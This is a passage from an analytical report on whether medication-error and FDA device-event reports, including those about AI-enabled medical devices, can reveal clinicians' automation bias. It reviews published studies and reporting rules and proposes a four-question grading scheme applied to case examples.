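| Accepted despite a warning that was easy to dismiss | 69 | 19.3% |
| Accepted only with deliberate effort | 28 | 7.8% |
| Blocked | 59 | 16.5% |

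A relevant warning appeared for 95 of the orders (27%), and another 44 produced only irrelevant warnings. Orders for pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can worsen heart failure, went through for patients with heart failure in 87.5% of attempts. Orders for 60 milliliters of insulin (6,000 units at the usual strength) instead of 60 units went through in 75%. The systems gave the most protection against a thousandfold overdose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, but no specific warning appeared in 37.5% of those attempts.

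One system gave no warnings for any of the wrong orders. Its managers had turned off all the alerts for an upgrade several months earlier and never turned them back on, and nobody noticed until the test. Prescribers there may have taken the lack of warnings as a sign that their orders were safe, or they may have been glad of fewer interruptions. Staff who did not know that the alerts were off could not have mentioned it in an incident report.

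A nurse who discovers an overdose knows the drug and the dose but usually not what the prescriber's screen showed. The hospital can investigate this by entering the order again for a test patient. If a clear warning appears, the prescriber probably saw it and dismissed it, so a reviewer should consider alert fatigue. If no warning appears, an omission error remains possible.

This reasoning holds only if the software and its settings are the same as on the day of the error. Schiff and colleagues tested their scenarios years after many of the reports, and not necessarily in the hospitals that had sent them. They found that alerts varied between sites using the same product, and even between users at one site who entered an order differently. Their results show that such orders can pass without a warning, but not that the software gave no warning in the reported events.

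A hospital that wants to test its own software may have trouble creating test patients and may have poor records of changes to the software, according to Schiff, Wright and colleagues in *Computerized Prescriber Order Entry Medication Safety (CPOEMS)*, a study for the FDA. Incident reports may not help much. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reporting systems in most jurisdictions have no core field for which record system was involved or what steps the user took in it.

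The 56% of orders that went through easily is also not an estimate of how many prescribing errors software misses, because the researchers chose the scenarios from reported errors, and an error that software stops at once is less likely to be reported. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* cites a broader measure from a study of a national sample of US hospitals, whose electronic records still failed to prevent 33% of known serious medication errors in 2018.

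Even a test on the right software can't establish automation bias, because people also miss errors without decision support, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' study did. To call the insulin order an omission error, a reviewer would need some evidence that the physician checked less carefully because they expected the software to catch mistakes. The people who entered the test orders can't provide that evidence, because they already knew the orders were wrong.

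*The vulnerabilities of computerized physician order entry systems* (Slight, Eguale and Amato, 2015), a companion study, describes confusion between critical and irrelevant alerts. Even when a warning appeared on the screen, the prescriber may therefore have clicked past it without recognizing its importance, rather than reading it and disagreeing.

### Reports that mention a missing alert

Some reporters do notice that the software gave no alert. In *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, Lawes and Grissinger (2017) studied 889 Pennsylvania reports from the first half of 2016. They selected the reports using the question about health IT that the state had added to its form in 2015.

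Facilities were still getting used to the question, and they attributed 45% more medication errors to health IT in the fourth quarter of 2015 than in the second.

About 69% of the errors reached the patient, and eight caused harm. Order entry was involved in 448 of the reports, and almost half of those described errors in entering or selecting data.

In 26 reports, the reporter mentioned that no alert had appeared. Lawes and Grissinger take this as a sign that health care professionals depend on alerts. They may well do so in general, but such a remark is weak evidence that the person involved in a particular error was depending on one. In one report, a patient received acetaminophen by mouth about an hour after an intravenous dose, and the reporter noted that the system had given no warning. The reporter evidently thought in hindsight that a warning would have helped. The published excerpt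 does not show whether the nurse expected one at the time or had looked for the earlier dose.

A search for reports coded as involving clinical decision support, the part of a health IT system that produces alerts, would have missed at least 18 of these 26. The form let reporters select the part of the system involved, but they selected clinical decision support in only eight of the 889 reports.

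Lawes and Grissinger also mention staff who did not give a drug because the electronic medication record did not prompt them that it was due. This is closer to an omission error, since the missing prompt led to the missed dose. But prompting is one of the main purposes of such a record, and a nurse with no other sign that a dose was due could reasonably have relied on the record.

Other reports describe alerts that did appear. Twenty-one of the reports mentioned a total of 26 alerts, only three of which led someone to change what they were doing. These counts don't measure how often clinicians ignore alerts, because a prescriber who heeds a warning and corrects the order has little reason to file a report.

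In one of these cases, a physician ordered 65,610 milligrams of aspirin instead of 81. The patient's home medication list wrongly gave the dose as 810 tablets a day. The physician, who overrode the maximum dose warnings, explained that they had simply reordered the drug as entered. A pharmacist questioned the order. A coder could reasonably record this as an ignored alert, but the physician also put too much trust in a figure stored by the software. Whether that is automation bias depends partly on whether a mistake a person typed into the record counts as automated output.

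Another patient received a dose of Lovenox based on a recorded weight of 148 kilograms, when the true weight was 46. The dose was probably about three times the correct one, and anyone who looked at the patient could have seen that the weight was wrong. This could be a commission error if the software calculated the dose and a clinician accepted it despite seeing the patient. Lawes and Grissinger do not report who or what calculated the dose. They also altered details of the narratives to protect confidentiality, so readers can't rely on the exact wording.

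### The Dutch reports and a larger US collection

*Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* covers all 4,161 incidents submitted to a Dutch national program between March 2010 and February 2011. The researchers attributed 668 of them (16.1%) to information technology. That share is well above the 6.1% in MEDMARX, but the MEDMARX figure includes only cases where the reporter marked order entry as a cause.

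IT incidents made up 21.5% of the reports from community pharmacies and 12.6% of those from hospitals. In pharmacies, 41% of the IT incidents involved choosing the wrong medicine, mostly because of similar names and poorly designed screens. In hospitals, 55% involved entering information into order entry systems. Most of these were probably slips. Automation bias could have affected a colleague who later accepted the wrong entry, but the researchers classified incidents by the principal source of the problem, which would usually be the original mistake.

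A larger US study drew on reports from more than 595 health care facilities between 2013 and 2018. According to ECRI's summary, researchers found 1,508 medication errors associated with health IT, about half of which reached the patient. Wrong doses made up 81% of the errors. They identified a usability problem in 97% of the reports, most often with data entry (43%) or workflow support (30%). Problems with alerting made up 16%, and problems with automation and default values 6%.

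An analyst looking for automation bias might start with the last two groups, about a fifth of the total. But an alerting problem can mean either a missing warning or too many warnings, which lead to opposite errors. Researchers using such databases often can't get more detail. For *Developing Evidence-based User Centered Design and Implementation Guidelines to Improve Health Information*, Ratwani and colleagues (2021) searched more than 1.7 million safety reports for usability problems and could not contact any of the reporters to clarify what they had written.

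A more recent Dutch study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) examined 992 incidents from 2022 and 2023 in which a patient's medication list was wrong, usually after hospital admission or discharge. They attributed 94% to human factors and only 2% to technical ones.

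The two studies selected different kinds of events and coded similar mistakes differently. Limmen and colleagues counted selecting the wrong box in an electronic record as a human error, but the US researchers would probably have called it a usability problem with data entry.

About a quarter of the Dutch incidents were "intervention errors", a category that includes staff who used outdated information and staff who never consulted the national medication record. Trusting an outdated list despite evidence that it was wrong may be automation bias, but it would have the same code as never opening the national record, which can't result from trusting that record too much.

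## Reading device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration

Hospital staff write most medication error reports, but manufacturers write most of the reports in MAUDE. A manufacturer can often determine whether its software worked as designed, but rarely why a clinician acted on the output.

### Who has to report, and when

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the duties of three groups. The time limits run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event.

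| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 calendar days | To the FDA within 30 calendar days | To the FDA within 30 calendar days, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 calendar days | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 calendar days | To the manufacturer only, within 30 calendar days |
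| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | To the manufacturer within 10 work days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report |

Manufacturers have five work days to report an event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Since August 2018, some have been able to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports.

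User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not physicians' offices. If a heart monitor in a family doctor's office misses a dangerous rhythm, the doctor has no duty to report it, even if the patient dies. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions either. If a nurse notices that dosing software has calculated ten times the right dose and stops the dose, the FDA will probably learn of the event only if the hospital reports it voluntarily or complains to the manufacturer.

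Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that user error can also contribute to a reportable event. But if the device works properly and nobody is seriously injured, the user's mistake is not a malfunction and nobody has to report it. Suppose a program misses one tumor in ten, as its label states. A radiologist relies on it and overlooks a visible tumor that the program missed, which a colleague finds the next day. This could be an omission error, but the rules don't require a report because the program performed as expected and the patient was unharmed.

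Software that gives probabilities raises a similar difficulty. If a program puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been sound. Babic and colleagues point out that a fault would show only across many patients, for example if the program gave the same 80% estimate to 100 people and only 30 of them had the disease. A clinician who trusted those estimates would often be wrong without any single case looking like a malfunction.

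### Software and reports that MAUDE leaves out

The reporting duties apply only to products that are legally medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took most electronic record software out of that category. It also excluded some decision support software for clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that analyzes medical images or signals from the body is still a device.

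The exclusion for decision support depends on what the maker intends, but clinicians may rely on a recommendation regardless of that intent. If they do and a patient is harmed, the event may never reach MAUDE. The hypothetical hospital's order software, which proposed 90 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child, might well fall under this exclusion.

Some reports about actual devices are missing too. According to the FDA, MAUDE may not include reports that companies made under special exemptions before June 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events after the FDA allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information. That figure covers medical devices in general, so it does not show how many reports about software are missing.

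### The early reports on health IT

For the 2012 study that expanded their classification, Magrabi and colleagues searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and retrieved 1,100 about health IT. After they removed duplicates and unrelated reports, the remaining 678 reports described 436 events. Counting each report as a separate event would have overstated the total by more than half.

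The researchers attributed 96% of the 712 problems in these events to the technology and 4% (about 28) to the interaction between people and computers. Almost half of the events were hazards. Forty-six (11%) harmed patients, and these included four deaths linked to health IT problems.

The corresponding share in Pennsylvania's reports was about three quarters, so the 4% reflects what device companies investigate and report more than how people use software. The 4% would be a poor upper limit on automation bias even if all 28 problems involved misplaced trust.

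### From 508 devices to 266 events

Australian researchers later looked for MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The FDA did not reliably record which devices used it, so the researchers compiled a list of 508 devices from seven journal articles and a radiology database, then searched for events reported between January 2015 and October 2021.

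They searched by approval number and by the names of the manufacturer and device, since few reports were linked to an approval number. For consumer products, they also searched the MAUDE website by hand. They then read each device's approval documents and marketing materials, and dropped the device if neither mentioned machine learning.

The researchers excluded five devices, which together had more than 18,000 search results, because they could not confirm that any of them used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, user facilities filed 11, and 14 were voluntary.

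One model of mammography X-ray machine accounted for 184 of the events (69%). In 203 events, most of them involving this model, the device failed to capture any data. The causes were mainly mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command or a part that came loose. In another 15 events, the device captured poor data, such as an image with a section cut off. Wrong or inaccurate results from the machine learning algorithm were the main problem in only 25 events.

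Two researchers independently classified each event and then agreed on a single main cause, using Magrabi's classification with three added categories. They attributed 248 events (93%) to the device and 18 (7%) to its use. They gave priority to the root cause the reporter identified. The reporter was usually the manufacturer, so the split partly depends on how companies explain their own products' failures.

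### What a relative risk of 4.2 means

Use problems were much more likely than device problems to appear in harmful events:

| Main cause | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 18 | 55.6% |
| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13.3% |

The relative risk is the first share divided by the second:

(10 / 18) / (33 / 248) = 0.556 / 0.133 = 4.2

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 7. The researchers considered this consistent with the English study, where the corresponding figure was also about four. However, the English figure was an odds ratio, and the odds ratio for the US data in the table above is (10 × 215) / (8 × 33), or about 8.1. The two studies agree on the direction of the difference, but it is partly a coincidence that both figures are about four.

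Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with only 18 use events. But with so few events, the share that involved harm is very uncertain. If these 18 were a random sample of use events, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 78%.

The mammography model accounted for 26 of the 43 harmful events, mostly extra X-rays after a failed scan, but it does not explain the result. In one of the 26, someone entered data incorrectly and biopsy markers ended up in the wrong place. If this error was the model's only use problem, then among the other 24 devices, harm occurred in 9 of 17 use events and 8 of 65 device events, a relative risk of about 4.3.

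Selective reporting is a more serious problem. It may also have inflated the English figure, and here the FDA's rules encourage it. Suppose that device faults and use problems each cause harm in 10 of every 100 events. Manufacturers report all 100 faults, but only 20 of the use problems: the 10 harmful ones and 10 of the 90 harmless ones. The database would then show harm in half of the use problems and a tenth of the faults, giving a relative risk of 5 when the true value is 1.

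The 18 events still support the more modest conclusion that an analyst who ignored use problems because they were only 7% of the total would miss a substantial part of the reported harm. Use problems made up 10 of the 43 harmful events (23%). The ratio does not show that a user's mistake is four times as likely as a device fault to injure someone.

It also does not measure the danger of automation bias. Eleven of the 18 events involved errors in carrying out a task, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient incorrectly. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings with their own. The scan failed to show a badly leaking heart valve, treatment was delayed, and the patient died. A clinician may have taken the scan as proof that the valve was sound, but the published summary does not describe the patient's other signs. Automation bias may also have played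 a part in the approval of a radiotherapy plan with the target in the wrong place.

Reports classified as device problems can also involve misplaced trust. One person became pregnant while relying on a contraceptive app that had wrongly predicted ovulation, and the researchers counted this as an algorithm error. That was reasonable, since the app was wrong and its user may have had no other information. But anyone looking for commission errors therefore has to read the 25 algorithm errors as well as the 18 use problems.

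There were also 11 near misses, including some in which users noticed that a device had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation and stopped it.

### "Normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack

The clearest accounts of people relying on a device came from consumers. The researchers attributed seven of the 18 use events to people using a device for a purpose it was not suited to. Six of these involved a consumer electrocardiogram (ECG) device, which records the heart's electrical activity. The device could recognize a normal heart rhythm and several abnormal ones but could not detect a heart attack.

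Five people received the result "normal sinus rhythm" while having a heart attack. One delayed seeking emergency care, two did not, one may have, and the outcome for the fifth was unknown. The person who delayed later wrote that an artery had been completely blocked, yet the device "said nothing was wrong". Another called an ambulance two minutes after using the device, despite the result.

The manufacturer attributed these events to use error because the label stated that the device did not detect heart attacks. The manufacturer also pointed out that a person's heart rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack. The devices may therefore have reported the rhythm correctly, and the mistake was to read "normal sinus rhythm" as "no heart attack".

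It is debatable whether this was automation bias. The person who delayed had symptoms worrying enough to check, and a normal rhythm did little to explain them. Waiting because the device raised no alarm fits the definition of an omission error. However, few people without medical training know that a heart attack can occur with a normal rhythm, and they have no practical way to check the result at home. The person may have misunderstood what the device was for without trusting its accuracy too much. A clearer message on the screen would help with that misunderstanding, but a more accurate rhythm algorithm would not.

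Attributing the five heart attack reports to use error also has little effect on the relative risk. If they counted as device problems instead, 9 of the remaining 13 use events would be harmful, and the ratio would rise to just over 5. That increase would come entirely from reclassifying reports, with no change in patient safety.

Clinicians can make similar mistakes about what a device is for. In a letter to health care providers, the FDA warned that some might not know the intended use of software that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain, and that patients could be misdiagnosed as a result. The Australian researchers had included such software in their search but found no related events in MAUDE. Perhaps no patient had been harmed, or perhaps clinicians who misunderstood the software did not realize there was anything to report.

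### Why later counts of AI devices disagree

Readers cannot always tell from the narratives whether the AI contributed to an event. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI or machine learning. They judged 25.2% of the reports possibly related to the AI and found too little information to classify another 34.5%. The true share could therefore be from about 25% to 60%, and this range does not show how often clinicians trusted the AI too much.

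Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The glucose monitor alone supplied 275 reports, more than the Australian study's entire collection. Babic and colleagues used the FDA's list of AI devices, while the Australian researchers had left out blood glucose meters because approval documents gave no evidence of machine learning.

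The coded fields in these reports give little help in identifying automation bias. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and most lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. An analyst often could not tell from the codes whether a wrong reading had misled a nurse on a ward or a patient at home.

The event type can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports were coded as deaths, but in both, the family member who called the company had not blamed the device. Many reports coded as glucose monitor malfunctions described user mistakes, such as testing with expired strips.

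One report coded as an injury concerned software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent referral. The company traced the false result to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. The result would have looked the same to a physician either way. Babic and colleagues do not report whether the physician had any reason to doubt it.

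The number of reports is a poor guide to which devices deserve attention. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both about emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Neither failure led to severe harm. But staff who depend on such alerts may not look at a patient until one arrives, so these two reports could be more relevant to omission errors than hundreds about glucose readings.

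Another analysis linked 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 to MAUDE through their clearance numbers. It found 489 events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The lack of linked reports for the other 655 devices is weak evidence that they were safe, because some were new and the Australian researchers found that few reports could be matched by number.

However, searching by name finds reports for only a slightly larger share of devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched by name for 903 devices and found MAUDE reports for 52 (5.8%), compared with 5.2% in the analysis that used clearance numbers. They also collected safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, which covered another 25 devices.

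Ren and colleagues examined which reported problems were associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that devices with a usage problem had 3.3 times the hazard of recall, meaning the rate of recall over time. The 95% credible interval was 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with almost no difference or a very large one.

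The paper's data do not support its claim that use-related problems were the most frequent trigger of recalls. Manufacturers also recalled 9 of the 18 devices whose reports had a code for insufficient information, and missing information is an unlikely reason to recall a product. A device with many reports probably has many kinds of codes and is more likely to be recalled. The usage code also covers any use the manufacturer did not expect, and excessive trust in the output would be only a small part of that.

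### Reuters's investigation of AI in surgery

A Reuters investigation published in February 2026 found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Only 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious cases involved the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system gained a machine learning feature in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the about four years after, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured, and most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed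 surgeons about the location of their instruments.

Reports per year rose about ninefold, but Reuters does not give the number of operations, and publicity about the AI feature could have made people more likely to report problems. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury.

Even if the display was wrong, a reviewer would need to know what else the surgeon could see. Following the display when visible anatomy contradicted it would be a commission error. If blood or swelling hid the anatomy, the surgeon may have had nothing better to follow.

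Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", a major vessel supplying the brain. If so, the surgeon may have trusted a wrong display or misread a correct one. A court order prevented Reuters from reviewing the records. The company that sold the system denies the allegations.

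Other reports may involve omission errors. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic blamed "user confusion" for some of these reports and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event. None of the reports mentioned an injury, and Reuters does not describe any other signs of an abnormal rhythm that someone might have overlooked.

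In another report, someone complained that ultrasound software was mislabeling parts of a fetus. The reporter had evidently noticed the errors, so the report is evidence that the software produced wrong output, but not that anyone believed it.

### Searching the new database

The FDA's new system, AEMS, should make device reports easier to find. The FDA planned to publish reports in real time and improve the download tools. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that reports in AEMS go back to 1986, while MAUDE covered only the last ten years. The reporting duties have not changed, so the longer record will have the same gaps.

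In May 2026, the FDA announced that it would stop supporting some adverse event codes in electronic reports. Anyone who tracks a code over time has to check whether it is still supported, because a sudden fall in reports could simply mean that manufacturers can no longer select it.

The codes that remain in use still mainly describe what the device did. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, device reports received between late April and late August 2026 included the code "Computer Software Problem" 11,850 times and "Use of Device Problem" 6,989 times. Another 72,988 reports had a code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem.

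None of the 46 most common codes describes a person relying on wrong output. If a clinician treated a patient based on a wrong reading, the manufacturer would probably choose "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which appeared 156,996 times in those four months. The same code would apply if the clinician had noticed the mistake and ignored the reading.

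## Deciding whether a report shows automation bias

The FDA's codes and the published classifications have no category for reliance on wrong output, so coders have to look for it in the narrative. Unless they agree on which questions to ask, one coder may find automation bias in every wrong dose that came from a screen, and another only where the clinician admitted to trusting the software.

### Four questions for a coder

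Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, summarize definitions of commission and omission errors that Skitka and colleagues used in simulated aviation tasks. In both, other evidence pointed to a problem but the person relied on the tool. The definitions have the same four parts, and a coder can ask a question about each:

| Part | Question | Do reports usually contain the answer? |
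|---|---|---|
| Output | Was the output wrong, or missing when it should have appeared? | Often for wrong output, seldom for a missing alert |
| Contrary evidence | Did the clinician have other information that pointed the other way? | Sometimes |
| Match | Did the clinician do what the output indicated, or take no action when no alert appeared? | Usually |
| Reason | Does the narrative suggest that the output, or the lack of it, was why? | Rarely |

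Reports usually document that the clinician's action matched the system's output, because that action led to the event. The clinician's reason for the action is the part coders most often have to infer.

A match between what the user did and what the system indicated is weak evidence of why the user did it. Alberdi and colleagues cite a definition of reliance under which the operator takes no action because the system indicates that all is well, and not merely by coincidence. A physician who signs an order for an overdose without rereading it or thinking about the software also takes no action when no alert appears, but does not meet this definition.

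The answers determine which of four grades a report receives. Automation bias is "shown" if the report documents all four parts. It is "possible" if the report documents the output and the match, contrary evidence was probably available, and the reason is unclear. It is "not assessable" if the report does not establish the output or the match, or does not indicate what else the clinician could have consulted. It is "absent" if the answer to any question is clearly no.

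Coders also need a rule for wrong information that a person entered. According to PSQH, users tend to forget that a device's information may depend on what people enter. A screen that displays someone's typing mistake should therefore count as wrong output for the next person who reads it, but not for the person who made the mistake, so coders need to grade each person's decision separately.

Output that is correct but hard to read does not count as wrong. ISMP Canada (2018) describes an incident in which staff misinterpreted how an electronic medication record displayed a dose and gave the wrong amount. Their mistake is not evidence that they trusted wrong information.

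### The Dilantin incident

The case of the patient who received diltiazem instead of Dilantin came from Canada's National System for Incident Reporting. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organization, based its bulletin *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016) on the case. A month later, its US sister organization, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), covered the same subject in *Understanding human over-reliance on technology* (2016), which PSQH carries. Both organizations used the incident to illustrate automation bias.

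A pharmacy staff member typed "dil" to bring up a list of brand and generic drug names. The staff member was interrupted and, on returning to the order, selected diltiazem 300 mg. PSQH attributes this error to automation bias. However, the list also offered the correct drug, so it was not wrong. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), a consultancy's commentary on the bulletin, calls the selection a "cursor error", the kind of slip that people make with any drop-down list.

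Under the four questions, the selection does not show automation bias. Automation bias may have contributed to what followed, because the screen now displayed the wrong drug and the staff member had an order for the right one. The staff member may have looked at the screen and assumed it was correct. But the interruption is an equally good explanation, and Patient Safety Solutions adds that the person was relatively new to the area.

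The evidence about the nurse is much stronger. The nurse noticed that the cabinet's display contradicted the handwritten record but accepted the display as correct. The account documents all four parts, so the grade is "shown".

That grade leaves some doubt about the nurse's reasoning. The nurse may have thought that the pharmacy had deliberately changed the drug, which would be misplaced trust in colleagues, or that diltiazem was the generic name for Dilantin, which would be a gap in knowledge. Neither explanation appears in the published account, and a coder who had to rule out every such possibility would never grade a case as shown.

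Patient Safety Solutions describes another case that looks just as convincing at first. A physician who seldom ordered insulin saw "U-100", the strength of the product, in a patient's records and took it for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy system had no dose limit for insulin and did not prompt a pharmacist to review the order. The dose surprised the nurse, who scanned the wristband and the syringe and looked at the electronic medication record. Everything matched, so the nurse gave the insulin. Still uneasy, the nurse then checked the patient's records again and found that the usual dose was 10 units. Prompt treatment with glucose prevented serious harm.

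Patient Safety Solutions attributes the nurse's decision in the insulin case to a belief that technology is always correct. The sequence of events fits that explanation, and the older records provided contrary evidence. But the physician had ordered 100 units, so the nurse may have deferred to the physician rather than the scanner, and the dose would have been the same either way. Deference to the prescriber cannot explain the nurse's action in the Dilantin case, because the prescriber's order contradicted the screen. The insulin case is therefore graded only "possible", though a remark from the nurse such as "the scan was fine, so I thought the dose was" would change the grade to "shown".

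### Radiotherapy plans that passed review

In one of the 266 MAUDE events involving machine learning devices, a user planning a patient's radiotherapy moved the target area with an accidental click. The user was working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently on a laptop with a small screen. The review and approval that followed did not catch the change, and the patient received an initial treatment in the wrong place. The report described no adverse consequences.

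The click was a slip, so the question is whether automation bias affected the approval. The reviewer accepted a wrong plan. They probably had the patient's scan, which would have shown that the target was in the wrong place, but the published summary doesn't include what they looked at or why they accepted the plan. They may have trusted the software to keep the target in place, trusted the colleague who drew it, or checked the dose but not the position. Automation bias is possible here, but the evidence is weaker than in the insulin case.

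The evidence that the mistake was visible is better in a near miss published by Clarity PSO (2018), a patient safety organization. A physician decided to treat part of a patient's neck as well as the upper back, but the planning scan did not fully cover the neck, so the plan had no scan data for part of the beam's path. A second planner reviewed the plan and the physician approved it before a physicist spotted the problem. The physicist's discovery is good evidence that a reviewer could have seen the gap, but it does not explain why two people missed it, so this case is also only possible automation bias.

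The order of events can rule out automation bias. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) describes a case in which staff had not saved a patient's table position after the first radiotherapy session. At the second session, a physician, the physics staff and a radiation therapist approved slight adjustments. Someone then accidentally clicked or dragged the mouse before the software sent the new position to the machine. The treatment site received only 0.4 of the planned 12 gray, and the patient's skin received an unintended dose of about 8 gray.

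A short report might describe both this case and the one with the moved target as "wrong position after accidental click; plan approved". But here the staff approved the position before the click, when it was still correct, so the approval shows no automation bias. A coder would need to grade the decision to start the beam separately, based on whether the therapist could have noticed beforehand that the table and lasers were out of position.

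### When the clinician had nothing else to consult

Following wrong output is not automation bias if the clinician had no contrary evidence. This can happen even in a hospital with a single integrated system, because some fields may update only at the daily backup, leaving outdated drug information in parts of the system until then (ISMP Canada, 2019).

Suppose a physician halves a patient's dose at 4 p.m., but the ward's medication record does not change until midnight. At 8 p.m., a nurse reads the old dose on the screen and gives it. Nobody has told the nurse about the change, the ward has no paper order, and the old dose is a normal one for that drug. A coder should record automation bias as absent, even though the nurse followed a wrong output and would readily say that the screen was the reason, because the nurse gave the screen no more weight than the available evidence warranted.

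That grade could have been different if the patient had said, "The doctor lowered that this afternoon," because the nurse would then have had a reason to call the physician. Coders should therefore record what the contrary evidence was and whether the clinician had noticed it, not just that the correct dose could be found somewhere in the hospital.

Even experts who carefully review a radiotherapy plan may see no sign of a fault. In one version of a problem with the planning program Monaco, the screen could show the dose in the intended place when the machine would deliver it elsewhere. A physician who approved such a plan could hardly have found the error on the screen, though an independent measurement of the dose might have revealed it.

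In their mammography research, Alberdi and colleagues found evidence that people may rely on a computer more than usual when better information is missing, even if they do not trust it. A coder who treated heavy reliance as bias would therefore be most likely to blame the clinicians with the fewest alternatives. The consumer electrocardiogram cases are harder to classify, because the users had worrying symptoms but no practical way to check what a normal rhythm meant.

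The table gives the answers for the main decisions:

| Decision | Output wrong or missing | Contrary evidence | Match | Reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member selects diltiazem from the list | No | Yes | No | No | Absent |
| Nurse gives diltiazem | Yes | Yes, and noticed | Yes | Accepted the display over the record | Shown |
| Nurse gives 100 units of insulin | Yes | Yes, in older records | Yes | Unclear | Possible |
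| Reviewer approves the moved target | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Possible |
| Physician approves the plan with missing scan data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Possible |
| Staff approve the position before the click | No | No | No | No | Absent |
| Nurse gives the outdated dose | Yes | No | Yes | Followed the screen | Absent |

None of these decisions is "not assessable", because people publish cases that have enough detail to learn from. Most ordinary reports, such as "wrong dose given, physician informed", would be graded "not assessable".

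### The nearest systematic evidence

*Problems with health information technology and their effects on care delivery* (Kim, Coiera and Magrabi, 2017) used the information value chain, a framework that follows the effects of a technology from the user to the patient, to review 34 studies. This is the same review that found no need to add categories to Magrabi's classification.

*Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (Coiera, 2019) illustrates the five steps of the chain with a clinician reading laboratory results. The clinician opens the electronic record (interaction) and finds a new and important result (information received). The clinician decides the patient needs a different drug (decision changed) and prescribes it (care process altered). The patient may then get better or worse (outcome changed), or the new drug may make no difference.

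Automation bias affects the step between receiving information and making a decision. Kim and colleagues connect system problems to errors of commission at this step, which makes their review more useful here than a count of display faults and injuries that omits the decision in between. But in the broad sense, an error of commission is any wrong action, including one caused by misreading a confusing screen. The review is therefore evidence that health IT problems lead to wrong decisions, but it does not show how many of those decisions involved misplaced trust.

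It can't provide a rate either, since most of the evidence it found was qualitative or came from case reports. To calculate a rate, researchers have to count what happens at every step. Coiera does this in a worked example of a system that gave feedback to cardiac rehabilitation teams. Of 1,000 quality indicators, 614 revealed a problem. The teams decided to act on 379 of those and carried out 31 of the actions, none of which changed an outcome.

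The teams therefore decided to act on 62% of the problems. Coiera could calculate this figure only because the data included the 235 problems that the teams decided not to act on. Incident reports rarely include the equivalent cases, in which a clinician received wrong information and ignored it.

Coiera also acknowledges that the chain does not explain in detail how a technology produces its effects. A coder could place a wrong dose under "information received" and the resulting order under "decision changed" without knowing whether trust, haste or a lack of alternatives led from one to the other. The coder has to use the question about the reason to establish this.

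### How often published analyses code for it

A low count of automation bias could mean that coders looked for it and did not find it, or that they never looked. A tally of 14 of the collections described so far, grouped by the scheme that researchers used, gives a clear answer:

| Coding scheme | Collections | Coded automation bias or over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Magrabi's classification or an adapted version | 11: the Australian state database, early MAUDE reports, England, Wales, three Swedish studies, Pennsylvania to 2012, ECRI's nine weeks, UHC, and machine learning devices | 0 |
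| Sociotechnical model | 1: Veterans Health Administration | 0 |
| Palojoki and colleagues' scheme | 1: Finnish university hospital | 0 |
| International codes for device problems | 1: AI devices in MAUDE | 0 |

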